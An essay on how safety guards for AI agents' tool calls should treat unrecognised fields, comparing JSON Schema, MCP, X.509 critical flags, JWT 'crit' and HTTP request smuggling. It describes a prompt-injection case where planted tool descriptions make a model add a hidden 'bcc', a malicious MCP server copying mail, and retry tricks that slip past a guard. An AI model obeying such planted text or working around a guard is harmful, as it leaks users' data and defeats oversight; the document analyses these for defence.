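# How safety guards should treat action fields they do not understand

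## What a guard can do with a field it does not recognise

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It usually does this by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In the setup that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes for developers, the application gives the model a list of tools, the model responds with a call, and the application's own code executes it. The call has no effect until that code runs, so another program can check it first.

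A guard is a component that fills this gap. It inspects a proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it before it runs. The program that carries out the action afterwards is the recipient. Here is a call to an e-mail tool in JSON, the text format of names and values that most tool calls use:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "accounts",
    "subject": "Q3 report",
    "body": "The figures are ready."
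  }
}
```

Each named part of a tool call is a field. The tool's publisher lists the fields a call may contain, and their types, in a machine-readable schema. Whoever runs the guard then writes rules about those fields. For an email tool, the rules might allow mail to colleagues and forbid passwords in the body. Suppose a call arrives with an additional field, `bcc`, which sends a hidden copy to somebody else, and the guard has no rule for it.

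A tool's schema often does not settle how a guard should treat a field it does not recognise. Most tool publishers write their schemas in JSON Schema, which by default lets a message carry any number of fields that the schema never mentions, according to *object*, a page of the language's reference documentation. To forbid them, the schema's author has to set the keyword `additionalProperties` to `false`. The author can also use the keyword to restrict unknown fields without forbidding them, for example by requiring them to hold text. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft that would make the language a formal internet standard, keeps the permissive default and describes `false` as one of the keyword's most frequent uses.

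The default matters for agents because many of them reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that relies on JSON Schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends the closed form for tools that take no parameters. But its example weather tool leaves the keyword out, so a server that correctly checked calls against that example would accept a weather request with a `bcc` field.

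Closing a schema can cause valid messages to fail. The `additionalProperties` keyword takes account only of fields in its own block of the schema, so if a developer closes an address schema and later combines it with an extension that adds a `type` field, every message with a `type` fails. A newer keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, fixes this. A closed schema also stops only undeclared fields, those absent from the tool's published schema. A new version of the tool may declare `bcc` while the guard's rules still date from the old one. The field then passes every schema check even though it is unrecognised, meaning that the guard has no definition or rule for it.

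### Four responses, two fields

The guard can refuse the whole call, strip the field and let the rest of the message through, pass the field on unchecked, or escalate by holding the call until a person decides. Engineers say a guard fails closed if it blocks the call whenever it cannot reach a decision, and fails open if it allows the call.

Which of these is safe depends on what the field does. The added `bcc` widens the action, since one more party receives the message. But a payment call might instead have an added `dry_run` field set to true, a common convention for rehearsing an operation without performing it, which narrows the action to almost nothing.

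| Response | E-mail call with added `bcc` | Payment call with added `dry_run` |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No e-mail goes out | No money moves, and no rehearsal takes place |
| Strip | The e-mail goes to the named addressee only | The payment goes through for real |
| Pass on unchecked | A hidden copy goes out if the recipient supports `bcc`; otherwise nothing changes | A rehearsal if the recipient supports `dry_run`; otherwise a real payment |
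| Escalate | A person sees the extra address and decides | A person sees that the call is a rehearsal and decides |

Stripping an unrecognised field is mostly a prudent compromise when the field is `bcc`. At worst, a user who wanted the copy does not get it, and the agent may say it was sent. Stripping is the worst choice for `dry_run`, because that field restricts the action, and removing it makes the action more dangerous than the one the model proposed. The same is true of a spending cap or a read-only setting. The guard cannot tell which fields are safe to strip, because nobody has described to it what an unrecognised field does.

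Passing on an unrecognised field is harmless if the recipient ignores the field, or if the field does no harm even when the recipient acts on it. For example, an e-mail tool that reads only `to`, `subject` and `body` will ignore a `bcc` field, so it carries out exactly the action the guard checked. But if the tool supports hidden copies, it will act on a part of the message that nothing has checked. It is often unclear whether the tool supports `bcc`, and an update can change this.

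The payment call shows how narrow this sense of "harmless" is. If the recipient ignores `dry_run`, the payment goes through, though the user may have wanted only a rehearsal. The guard's policy has not failed, because the guard examined and approved a payment of that amount to that payee. This reasoning also assumes that the guard and the recipient read the same message, which is false when there is a parser differential, in which two programs read the same bytes as different messages.

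Refusing is the only automatic response that does no direct damage in either example. It can also add little work, since a model that made the field up needs only one retry. *Gecko*, a simulation environment for improving agents' tool calls, contains a validator that refuses any call with a field outside the tool's schema and immediately returns an error (*Gecko* (2026) gives the full sequence of checks). The Model Context Protocol specification likewise has clients return validation errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry.

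A model that receives an error about `dry_run` can retry without the field, which turns the call into an ordinary-looking live payment. The effect is the same as if the guard had stripped the field itself. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a similar problem in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Programs used to respond to a failed connection by retrying with the newest feature switched off, which let an attacker on the network disable the feature unnoticed. A guard could reduce this risk by recording the calls it refuses and escalating any retry that differs from a refused call only by the missing field.

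Escalation to a human has support in the MCP specification, which recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that clients show users the inputs before sending it. *Securing LLM Superpowers* (2025), a blog post by the security company Netskope on attacks through MCP, recommends logging the event and notifying the user when a trusted tool receives an unexpected parameter, such as a new `bcc` in an e-mail call. People will understand `bcc` at a glance, but they will do no better than the guard with a field named `opts` and a value of 7. If an agent works through the night with nobody available to answer, escalating has the same effect as refusing but takes longer.

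### Where such fields come from

Some unrecognised fields come from a newer version of the tool or of the protocol around it. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change while clients are using it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 version of the protocol removes the opening handshake and has every request carry its protocol version and the client's identity in a field named `_meta`. The specification makes those entries mandatory, so an older guard that stripped them as unknown would make every valid request invalid.

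Refusing every unrecognised field can block harmless requests. OpenAI added a field named `strict` to its tool definitions, but vLLM, an open-source server for language models that imitates OpenAI's interface, did not support it. In *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, a thread on vLLM's forum, Kevin reported that the server rejected requests containing the field with the message "Extra inputs are not permitted". It did so even when the value was `false`, which only keeps the older, looser behaviour. The workaround in the thread was to remove the field. This is safe when the value is `false`, but when it is `true` it repeats the `dry_run` problem, because the request goes through without the restriction.

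A second source of unrecognised fields is the model's own error. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), on tool calling with long inputs, treats invented arguments as a common fault in generated calls and filters them by comparing each argument's name with the schema. Invented fields often look helpful. dottxt, a company that makes software for structured model output, gives the example in its *additionalProperties* documentation of a `notes` field that no downstream program can handle. An open schema lets the field pass validation silently, and it causes a bug later. OpenAI's strict mode addresses the error during generation. It makes calls reliably follow the schema and requires `additionalProperties` to be `false` throughout, whereas adherence without it is "best effort".

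Attackers are the third source. The Netskope post describes how someone who controls one tool can plant instructions in its description that lead the model to add a hidden-copy recipient when it calls a different, legitimate e-mail tool. The resulting call has the right tool name and a plausible addressee, so the extra field is the only visible sign of the attack.

The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) describes a real theft by hidden copy through postmark-mcp, a replica of a legitimate e-mail package for agents. Version 1.0.16, which came from the attacker, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, places the change in the same version. The tool added the `bcc` after the agent had sent its call, so a guard on tool calls could not have detected it. Koi,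 a security company that analysed the package, stressed that the AI assistant could not detect it either. The useful measures against this kind of attack apply to the tool that receives the call, such as pinning it to a version that someone has reviewed.

A new release may have introduced the `bcc` field and the user may have asked for it, the model may have guessed that an e-mail tool ought to have one, or an attacker may have planted it. If the guard could tell which had happened, it could choose among the four responses much more easily. It could adapt to the new version, correct the model, or block the attacker. Fetching the latest schema helps a little, since the model probably didn't invent a field that the schema now declares. It does not rule out an attacker, who may have written the schema.

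### The case for tolerance

The older practice in internet engineering is to accept unknown input. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel wrote that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", advice that engineers now call the robustness principle. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, note that in the preceding sentence Postel acknowledged that people might interpret the specification differently. Tolerance was meant to protect against flaws in the specification, and they accept that specifications will always have flaws.

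A second argument is that upgrades are slow. If every program along a path has to understand a new field before anyone can use it, nobody can use it until the slowest program is upgraded. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) compares e-mail and the web with SIP, a protocol for setting up internet phone calls. All three carry named header fields of the same basic design. E-mail and web programs generally ignore headers they do not understand, and Thomson and Pauly found no evidence of significant barriers to new ones. Many phone networks, however, route calls through intermediaries that generally do not ignore unknown fields. New fields therefore do not reliably arrive, and features stay unavailable until somebody updates the intermediary. A guard is in the same position as these intermediaries. The harm in SIP was delay, though, and the protocol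 can still take on new features.

Other protocols fared worse. The TCP extension Fast Open needs cooperation from the whole network path. Very few paths rejected it, but those few were enough to prevent its deployment. The designers of TLS 1.3 abandoned the old method of negotiating versions because so many servers and intermediaries broke when they received a new version number. In the domain name system, adding a new type of record took years of coordination, so people put their new data into the general-purpose text record instead.

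Refusing every new field can encourage that last habit. Tool developers who cannot get `bcc` past a guard have the same incentive to pack the option into a field the guard already accepts, such as a free-text `notes`. The guard would then receive no unrecognised field, and few rules could detect the new function.

GREASE is an attempt to keep such joints working in TLS. One side, usually the client, lists the options it supports, and the other picks from the list. The specification requires the second side to ignore options it does not recognise, but a program with a bug may reject them instead. Nobody notices the bug while no unknown options exist, so it spreads until a new option arrives and the joint has "rusted shut", a metaphor that Benjamin uses and credits to Adam Langley. Benjamin therefore reserved a set of values that will never have a meaning, for clients to include at random.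 A correct server ignores them, while a faulty one fails straight away, when its makers can still repair it.

Thomson and Pauly credit the method with revealing some problems in TLS but consider it superficial, since it exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism, and they regard its value elsewhere as unproven. Tool calls present a further difficulty because an argument is part of an instruction, so ignoring `dry_run` changes what the call does. A TLS server can safely ignore an unknown option in an offer and pick another. Even in TLS, this tolerance covers only offers, and a client must break off the connection if the server *selects* a value that the client does not recognise.

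### The case for strictness

Thomson and Schinazi, writing on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols, reject one part of the robustness principle. They agree that software should survive defects and attacks, but not that it should quietly accept input the specification did not provide for, because over time this causes what they call protocol decay.

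When one program sends something slightly wrong and others tolerate it, its makers get no complaints and leave the fault in place. Newer programs then have to tolerate the fault too, or they cannot communicate with the old one, and eventually it is in effect part of the standard. For instance, some TLS servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, even though the specification allowed extensions in any order. Those servers were so common that makers of client software had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

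From this they derive two situations that sustain themselves. If most programs enforce the specification, a new program that breaks it fails at once, and its makers have to fix it before anyone can use it. But once most programs tolerate violations, a faulty new program works, and everyone who comes later has a strong incentive to tolerate the same faults. A lone strict guard among tolerant tools will therefore reject calls that work everywhere else, and users will blame the guard. They add that leniency does the most lasting harm in a protocol's early years, when the quirks of the first programs shape all later ones. This applies to agent protocols, which are still in their early years.

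The proposed alternative, "virtuous intolerance", is to fail visibly and send an error that helps whoever made the mistake. The argument seems strong, even obvious, for invented fields in tool calls, because the model that made the mistake can read the error and try again within seconds. It is weaker for fields from a newer tool version, because the guard is what has to change.

They also argue that people confuse strictness with a ban on extension. A good extension mechanism lays down in advance what a program must do with an element it has never met, so that new elements become "entirely expected". Extension fails when it relies on each program to improvise. A rule can also fail by being too harsh. The specification of BGP, which routes traffic between networks, once required a router to reset the whole session after an invalid update. Few implementations complied. Many treated the affected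 route as withdrawn and kept the session running, and a later standard adopted that practice, with a fixed action for each kind of error. A guard that refuses one call imposes a far smaller penalty than one that ends the agent's session, so users are more likely to accept it.

Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that somebody can update. If nobody can update the software, strictness only excludes people. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies in all situations.

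How much of this older dispute applies to guards is less clear than the resemblance suggests. Thomson and Pauly, whose examples make up most of the case for tolerance above, exclude deliberate blocking from their document. They note that some deployments prohibit unknown capabilities as a matter of policy, especially functions that seek to give security guarantees, "like firewalls". A guard on tool calls belongs in that category. The history of TCP and TLS is mainly one of bugs and neglect, so it cannot show that deliberate refusal is a mistake. It is still evidence that refusal will deprive users of features, because a phone feature that an intermediary blocks is equally unavailable whether the block was policy or accident.

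Thomson and Schinazi add that intolerance needs strong support from the specification, or it leads to workarounds and splits the community. A guard that refuses unknown fields on its own authority lacks that support. X.509 certificates, which are used to establish a website's identity, include that support in the message itself, where the sender sets a critical flag on the fields that a recipient must either understand or reject.

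## X.509 certificates: the sender marks what must be understood

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents an X.509 certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name such as `shop.example`. A certification authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check such claims, signs the certificate. Browsers start with the keys of only a limited number of authorities, so they usually have to check a chain in which a known authority signs an intermediate authority's certificate and the intermediate signs the website's. Certificates can travel over untrusted networks because any change to their contents invalidates the signature.

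The first two versions of the X.509 certificate format had a fixed set of fields, which proved too few when people tried to secure e-mail with them in the 1990s. Version 3, which the standards bodies finished in June 1996, lets certificates carry extensions, and any organisation can define new ones. Software that checks certificates will therefore sooner or later meet an extension its makers had never heard of, just as a guard on tool calls will meet unfamiliar fields. For certificates, though, the designers of X.509 decided in advance what the software should do. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), which engineers usually call RFC 5280, gives the rule in the form that applies on the internet.

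### How the critical flag works

Each extension has three parts. The identifier is a registered number that shows which kind of extension it is. The critical flag is a single true-or-false value, false unless the issuer sets it. The value is a string of bytes with the actual contents, and software can skip the whole string without decoding it. A program that checks a certificate deals with each extension as follows:

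1. It looks up the identifier among those it recognises.
2. If it does not recognise the identifier and the extension is critical, it must reject the whole certificate.
3. If it does not recognise the identifier and the extension is non-critical, it may ignore the extension and carry on.
4. If it recognises the identifier, it must process the extension, whatever the flag's value. If a critical extension contains information that it cannot process, it must reject the certificate.

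The "critical" flag matters only when software does not understand an extension. The name is unfortunate because it suggests importance. Authorities must include an extension identifying the issuer's signing key in nearly every certificate, yet Cooper forbids them to mark it critical. That extension only helps software find the next certificate in the chain, so skipping it will not make a program accept a certificate it should have refused. The flag belongs on extensions that, if skipped, could lead software to accept a bad certificate.

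Name constraints are the clearest case. A university may want its own intermediate authority to issue certificates for its many websites. Without a limit, that authority could also certify any other website. The name constraints extension sets the limit by listing the names that certificates further down the chain may or may not contain. Exclusions override permissions, and the extension may appear only in an authority's certificate.

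Suppose the limit is `university.example`, and a thief steals the university's signing key and issues a certificate for `bank.example`. A browser that understands name constraints rejects the certificate. A browser too old to understand them rejects the chain if the extension is marked critical. Otherwise it skips the limit, finds that every signature is valid and accepts the thief's site as the bank. To prevent this, the standard requires authorities to mark name constraints critical.

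However, the old browser also rejects the university's genuine sites, since it cannot check whether `library.university.example` falls within a limit it cannot interpret. The standard includes two measures meant to limit such rejections. It lists eight extensions, including name constraints, that every conforming application must recognise, and it warns issuers that marking other extensions critical may stop their certificates from working in general use. The first measure works only if software makers support the listed extensions, and for years some of the largest did not.

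### The Korean certificates

About twenty years ago, many Korean authorities issued certificates with critical policy extensions, which identify the rules under which an authority issued a certificate. The Korean government reportedly required citizens to use these certificates when dealing with it. Mozilla's cryptography library, NSS, did not support policy extensions and would not even import the certificates. In *Allow NSS to import certs with unsupported critical extensions*, a thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, the developer nelson accepted that the standards required this and proposed a workaround.

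The proposal would have changed three lines of code so that NSS counted all three types of policy extension as supported. NSS would then have accepted the Korean certificates and ignored the policies in them. Several developers had already worked on real support for more than a year, and users would have had to wait roughly another year for it.

nelson argued that policy checks suit closed systems, such as a bank's own application, which has a list of the policies it will accept. A browser visits every kind of site and has no such list. It would do better to show users which policies a certificate claims to follow and let them judge. There is something to this, because a policy identifier restricts nothing until somebody compares it with a list. But the issuers had set the flag, and the flag's only function is to exclude software that cannot process the extension. The three-line change would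 have made NSS claim an ability it did not have.

The developer who took on the bug considered ignoring the extensions unacceptable. He pointed out that the standard requires software to reject such certificates during validation, when it decides whether to trust them, but allows it to store them. nelson replied that moving the check would not be enough, since Korean users needed their certificates to pass validation. Mozilla moved it anyway, so NSS now imported the certificates but still rejected them at validation, with an error identifying the unknown critical extension. In a test, a server could start with one of the certificates installed, and a client could connect to it by overriding the verification.

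nelson later attached a patch with an optional build setting that would have counted the missing extensions as supported after all. It broke a major rule, the developer conceded, "but sometimes we have to do things to keep the lights on."

While working on the first patch, the developer had also found that NSS contained two very inconsistent tables of known extensions. One listed policy extensions as supported and the other did not. Whether software "recognises" an extension therefore depends on a list that somebody has to maintain, and a wrong entry disables the critical flag without causing an error. A guard's list of known fields has the same weakness. If an operator adds `bcc` to the list to stop the refusals but writes no rule for it, the guard will let every hidden copy through.

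### The exception for name constraints

With name constraints, the issuers gave way. Apple's operating systems did not support the extension at first, and neither did the 0.9.8 branch of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, so both rejected every certificate chain in which it was marked critical. *Removing the exception to allow non-critical name constraints* (Sleevi, 2019), a Google engineer's message to an industry mailing list, calls this "exactly the intended behaviour" but also a chicken-and-egg problem. An authority could not both follow the standard and have its certificates work on Apple's products. The strict rule therefore discouraged authorities from using the limit it was supposed to protect.

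The rules for public certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and software makers. In 2012 it passed *Ballot 75*, which says that name constraints "should" be marked critical, whereas the standard says "must". Issuers could leave the critical flag off until software "used by a substantial portion of Relying Parties worldwide" supported the extension. Until then, the constraints would apply on platforms that understood them and have no effect on others.

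By that test, the exception should have ended long ago. OpenSSL added support in March 2010, though it maintained the old branch until the end of 2015. Apple added support in iOS 9 in September 2015 and in macOS Sierra a year later. Sleevi concluded in 2019 that the condition probably no longer held, and suggested removing the exception in April 2020.

Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek authority that uses name constraints for several of its intermediates, objected. HARICA had seen open-source tools and services that would break if the extension were critical, and some of its customers complained that visitors with old devices could not reach their sites. He also questioned the benefit, since the major browsers already enforced name constraints and software must process any extension it recognises, whether or not it is marked critical. Another participant, Tadahiko Ito, worried that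 small connected devices might be unable to handle a critical extension or even to receive an update.

Sleevi (2020), in *Critical Name Constraints*, answered that the flag was meant to break such systems: "If something breaks, *good*". The industry supervises and audits constrained authorities less strictly because the constraint is supposed to limit the damage they can do. Software that ignores the constraint is therefore protected by neither strict auditing nor the constraint itself. Sleevi's only regret was having allowed the exception.

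The two sides largely agreed that the flag affects only software that does not understand the extension, and that the people who use that software are either cut off or exposed. Sleevi's argument seems stronger because the limit replaces another safeguard; HARICA's would be better if the limit were an additional precaution. Sleevi (2021), in *Critical nameConstraints*, recorded a plan to phase out the exception in 2022, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* still contain it. The original exception was to last until support was widespread. The current one has no end date or support threshold, and applies whenever compatibility with "certain legacy applications" makes it necessary.

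Thomson and Schinazi's condition for successful strictness is that the specification supports it, which was true in both disputes. That support kept Mozilla from ignoring the flag but did not stop issuers from omitting it.

### Extensions that software only partly understands

The rule is less clear when a program understands only part of an extension. Chadwick (2008), in *Lack of clarity in X.509*, a message to the standard's mailing list, reported that a colleague had tested several browsers with critical and non-critical extensions and found that the browsers behaved differently. The colleague thought this was partly because the standard was not specific enough. As an example, Chadwick described a critical extension that lists alternative names for the certificate's subject, and asked whether a program that understands only some of the names should ignore the others or reject the certificate.

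Chadwick was asking about X.509 itself, and RFC 5280 had offered an answer a month earlier. Taken literally, its clause about information that the software cannot process requires the software to reject the certificate. But the RFC gives finer rules for particular extensions. A certificate may list the purposes for which its key is valid, and a program need not recognise every purpose as long as it finds the one it needs. If a critical name constraint covers a kind of name that the program cannot handle, the program must reject the certificate only if a name of that kind appears further down the chain.

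These rules differ because the extensions have different effects. An additional name or purpose expands what a certificate can be used for, so a program that ignores one does not use the certificate that way. Ignoring part of a constraint removes part of the protection, because a constraint limits what the certificate can be used for. The standard's drafters could work this out for each extension because they knew what each one meant.

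The Go programming language's certificate library takes the tolerant approach to Chadwick's example. The code in Langley's *crypto/x509*, a change to that library, treats the list of alternative names as handled if it can read at least one of them.

Langley's change was mainly meant to separate reading a certificate from trusting it, as Mozilla had done. Go's library used to fail as soon as it read an unknown critical extension. This caused problems for web servers, because a server has to read its own certificate to find out which site names it covers, but the visitor's browser is responsible for checking that it can handle the extensions. After the change, the library records the identifiers of unhandled critical extensions in a list, and verification fails if the list is not empty, except when the operating system does the verifying and handles the extensions itself. An application that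 can handle one of the listed extensions can do so and then delete its identifier from the list.

This is a sensible way to extend a checker without rewriting it, but the library doesn't check that the application has processed the items it removes from the list. One of the tests that came with the change empties the list without processing anything, and verification then succeeds. A guard that let plug-ins take responsibility for unknown fields would likewise have no check that the plug-ins had handled them.

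rustls-webpki, a certificate library for the Rust language, has two policies for unknown extensions. `Strict`, the default, returns an error if the extension is critical, and `IgnoreCritical` lets it pass. The choice is internal to the library, so an application that uses it cannot simply switch to the looser policy when a certificate fails.

### The same idea in signed tokens

Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, an internet standard with the number RFC 7515, brought the critical flag to JSON. Many websites use the format for tokens that a user's software presents with each request after logging in. A token has a header of named parameters, and the sender can list some of those names under `crit`. In this invented header, the issuer ties the token to one laptop:

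```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["device"],
  "device": "laptop-41"
}
```

If the recipient does not understand and support `device`, it must treat the signature as invalid. Without the `crit` entry, it would have to ignore `device`, because the standard requires recipients to ignore unknown parameters that are not on the `crit` list. Senders must not leave the list empty or include the standard's own parameters or names that are missing from the header. According to a complaint in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the companion standard for tokens appears to contradict the default, since one of its steps lets software ignore an unknown parameter only if a specification says so.

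Several popular libraries did not enforce `crit`. OSV's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026) reports that PyJWT, a token library for Python, accepted tokens whose critical extensions it did not understand. Version 2.12.0 fixed the fault in March 2026, nearly eleven years after the standard appeared. OSV's *CVE-2026-35042* (2026) describes the same fault in fast-jwt, a library for Node.js, up to version 6.1.0. Both entries have a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026) adds a 2025 example in the Python library Authlib, with the same score.

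This fault stays hidden in ordinary use, like the faults that Benjamin's random values expose in TLS, but a single test can reveal it. Go's certificate library has such a test, which creates a certificate with a made-up critical extension and checks that verification fails.

Safety's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, warns that an attacker could craft tokens with restrictions that PyJWT would silently ignore, such as a required second login factor or a limit on what the token permits. The practical danger is probably narrower, because PyJWT still checked signatures and an attacker could not create a valid token without the issuer's key. An attacker is more likely to misuse a genuine token, for example by copying the one above and using it from another machine. Safety also notes that when a system uses several libraries, some may reject a token that others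 accept.

Libraries that do enforce `crit` let applications take over the handling of critical parameters, much as Go does. *Interface CriticalHeaderParamsAware* (Dzhuvinov, 2015) documents a Java library in which verification fails unless the library processes a critical parameter itself or defers it to the application. Debian's *types.CritOption.md*, which documents another token library, describes an option that suppresses the "not recognized" error. It warns that the option neither processes the parameter nor checks that it is present, and leaves both to the application.

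### Who could set the flag on a tool call

With the critical flag, a guard could determine whether an action is still acceptable without a field it does not recognise. Without interpreting either field, it could refuse a call in which an unknown `dry_run` is marked critical, and strip an unknown `bcc` that is not.

But a certificate's flag is trustworthy because the issuer sets it and signs the certificate, so the party whose powers the certificate limits cannot alter it. The university in the earlier example cannot clear the flag on its own name constraint. In a tool call, the model would be flagging fields it wrote itself, possibly under the influence of text that an attacker has planted. An attacker who adds a `bcc` will leave it unflagged. A signature on the call would not help, since the agent would be signing whatever it had written.

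A flag from the model would still be of some use, because the two settings carry different risks. If a guard obeys every critical flag, whoever set it, the worst that can happen is a needless refusal. A model could mark a spending cap as critical, and no guard that follows this rule would strip it. But the guard cannot treat a missing flag as permission to ignore a field.

The X.509 rule is also hard to copy because a guard checks actions but does not carry them out. A browser both checks a certificate and acts on it, so an extension it ignores has no effect on what it does. If a guard ignores an unmarked `bcc` field, the e-mail tool behind it may still send the hidden copy. For a guard, the equivalent of ignoring an extension is stripping the field, not passing it on.

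The tool's publisher is a better candidate for setting the flag, because it knows what each field does and could put the flag in the schema, where neither the model nor an attacker's text in the conversation can change it. The web's certificate system has a close precedent. Domain owners can publish contact details in the domain name system for certificate authorities to use when they check who controls a domain. The CA/Browser Forum's requirements let an owner mark these entries critical to stop authorities that do not understand them from issuing certificates for the domain. The domain owner sets the flag, and a certificate applicant cannot remove it through the application.

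A publisher's flag would work best for new versions of a tool. If a payment tool gained a spending cap, its publisher would mark the field as critical in the schema, and a guard that had the new schema but no rule for the field would refuse the action. The flag would not help with fields that the model invents or that an attacker adds without declaring them, because the schema has no entry for them. The guard would still have to refuse those by default.

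A dishonest publisher would gain little from the flag. If the guard refuses unrecognised fields marked critical and strips the other unrecognised ones, none get past it, however the publisher sets the flag. The publisher could mark a spending cap as safe to strip, so that payments went through without it, but someone who controls the tool can ignore the cap anyway, just as postmark-mcp copied e-mails after the agent's call had left.

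Careless publishers are the more likely problem. An X.509 extension is non-critical unless the issuer marks it critical. That default is tolerable when a standard specifies the right setting for each common extension and auditors check the issuers. Most tool publishers have no such standard or auditors, and many would never set the flag. A schema should therefore treat every field as critical until its publisher declares that removing it is safe.

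That default would put publishers under the same pressure as the certification authorities. Each new field would make calls fail at every guard without a rule for it, and the quickest fix would be to declare the field safe to strip, whether or not it was. A publisher could do this in a routine tool update that nobody else reviews, whereas the certification authorities needed a ballot to make their concession.

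## HTTP request smuggling: two programs read one message differently

A critical flag, like any rule a guard applies, works only if every program that reads the message finds the same fields in it. If the guard and the recipient parse the message differently, which is called a parser differential, the guard can correctly approve its own reading while the recipient carries out another. The best-studied example is HTTP request smuggling, in which an attacker hides a second web request inside a harmless-looking first one.

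Large websites usually receive browsers' requests through a front-end proxy, which rejects some (for example, outsiders' requests for an administration page) and forwards the rest to a back-end server for processing. Opening a new connection to the back end for every request would be slow, so the proxy often keeps a few connections open and sends many users' requests over them, one after another.

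HTTP/1.1, the version of the web's protocol that many sites still use on these connections, puts no marker between requests. The back end knows that a new request has begun only because it has finished reading the last one, so it needs to know how long each request is. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *RFC 9112*, the current standard, define two header fields for this:

- `Content-Length` gives the size of the body, the part of the message after the headers, as a number of bytes.
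- `Transfer-Encoding`, with the value `chunked`, announces that the body comes in pieces. Each piece starts with its own size, and a piece of size zero marks the end. This suits a sender that does not know the total size in advance.

### How a request gets past the front end

Suppose a request arrives with both fields, and the front end supports only `Content-Length`. It treats the stated number of bytes as the content of a single request for a harmless page, and forwards the whole request. The back end supports `chunked` and reaches the zero-size piece before the end of those bytes. It ends the request there and treats the remaining bytes as the start of the next one, which may be for the administration page. The front end treated those bytes as content, so it never applied its rule about administration pages to them.

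Request smuggling can also harm other users. If the leftover bytes form only part of a request, the back end joins them to the next request on the connection, which is probably somebody else's. HTTP/1.1 also has no request numbers and matches responses to requests by their order, so one extra request can shift every response after it. PortSwigger, a web security company, says in its summary of the problem, *The Desync Endgame Begins*, that this typically leaves users logged into each other's accounts.

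The front end ignored `Transfer-Encoding`, a field it did not recognise, and passed it on to a back end that supported it. This field determines where the message ends, so the two programs interpreted everything after that point differently.

### What the standard requires when both lengths appear

The overlap between the two fields has a mundane origin. Some early programs sent `chunked` to mark the end of the message and added an estimated `Content-Length` so that the recipient could draw a progress bar. The standard therefore let `Transfer-Encoding` override `Content-Length`, when it could have declared the two incompatible. The rules are now stricter:

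1. A sender must not put both fields in one message.
2. If both arrive anyway, `Transfer-Encoding` takes precedence, and the recipient "ought to" handle the message as an error.
3. A server may reject such a request or process it by `Transfer-Encoding` alone. Either way it must close the connection after responding.
4. An intermediary that chooses to forward the message must first remove `Content-Length`.

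Closing the connection discards any leftover bytes before the server can mistake them for a request. BGP's designers eventually gave up a similarly harsh session reset, but closing the connection is easier to justify here because once two programs may disagree about where a message ends, nothing later on the connection is reliable. Removing `Content-Length` protects the next program in the chain by leaving it only one way to determine the message's length.

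Like X.509, the specification by Fielding and colleagues treats unknown elements differently depending on what they do. A server that does not understand a transfer coding should refuse the request with the error "Not Implemented". But a recipient must ignore any chunk extension it does not recognise. Chunk extensions are small notes attached to the pieces of a chunked body. They do not affect where the message ends, and each program along the way is likely to remove them.

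Another rule covers HTTP/1.0, which did not have `Transfer-Encoding`. If a message labelled 1.0 contains that field, an old intermediary has probably passed it along without understanding it. The recipient must treat the message's length as faulty, even if there is a `Content-Length`, and close the connection after processing the message.

In July 2021, while the standard was still in draft, Nottingham told the HTTP working group that researchers had apparently found a deployment where smuggling was possible even though the programs followed the specification closely. The group had to decide whether to strengthen "ought to" to "should" or "must". The final text of June 2022 kept "ought to" but required the connection to be closed. The popular web server nginx was already stricter. *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding* (Dounin, 2021) made it refuse all requests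 with both headers, on the grounds that no client had ever been allowed to send them and that in practice only attackers would.

Ignoring a field can create a vulnerability even when a standard permits it. A client uses the `Upgrade` field to ask to switch the connection to another protocol, but the server may ignore the request and keep reading HTTP/1.1. *RFC 9931*, a March 2026 standard by Schwartz, addresses clients that save time by sending data in the new protocol before the server has agreed. If the server does not switch, it reads that data as HTTP requests, so an untrusted application that supplies the data can make requests in the client's name.

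`CONNECT`, which asks a proxy to open a tunnel to another machine, has the same problem. Schwartz requires clients that use it on behalf of untrusted programs to wait for the proxy's agreement or announce that the connection will close afterwards. Proxies must close the connection whenever they refuse a tunnel, which will often slow down clients that behaved correctly. Likewise, a sender that relies on `dry_run` needs to confirm beforehand that the recipient supports it.

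### From a 2005 paper to the case against HTTP/1.1

Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin described request smuggling in 2005. Watchfire released their work, and the abstract in its announcement, *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* (Segal, 2005), attributes the problem to servers and other devices that fail to handle malformed requests properly. Klein (2020) recalled in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* that little followed for years. PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks*, by James Kettle, revived the subject in 2019. Kettle attributes the neglect to a reputation for difficulty and collateral damage. He developed a more reliable way to find the fault and used it to compromise PayPal's login page.

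Six years later, in *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025), Kettle concluded that patching had failed. The paper describes a flaw inside the network of Cloudflare, which runs front ends for a large share of the web. The flaw exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Kettle accepts that every attack in the paper exploits a mistake in a particular program. But he argues that the protocol separates requests so weakly that tiny mistakes become critical, and that with thousands of implementations there will always be more mistakes.

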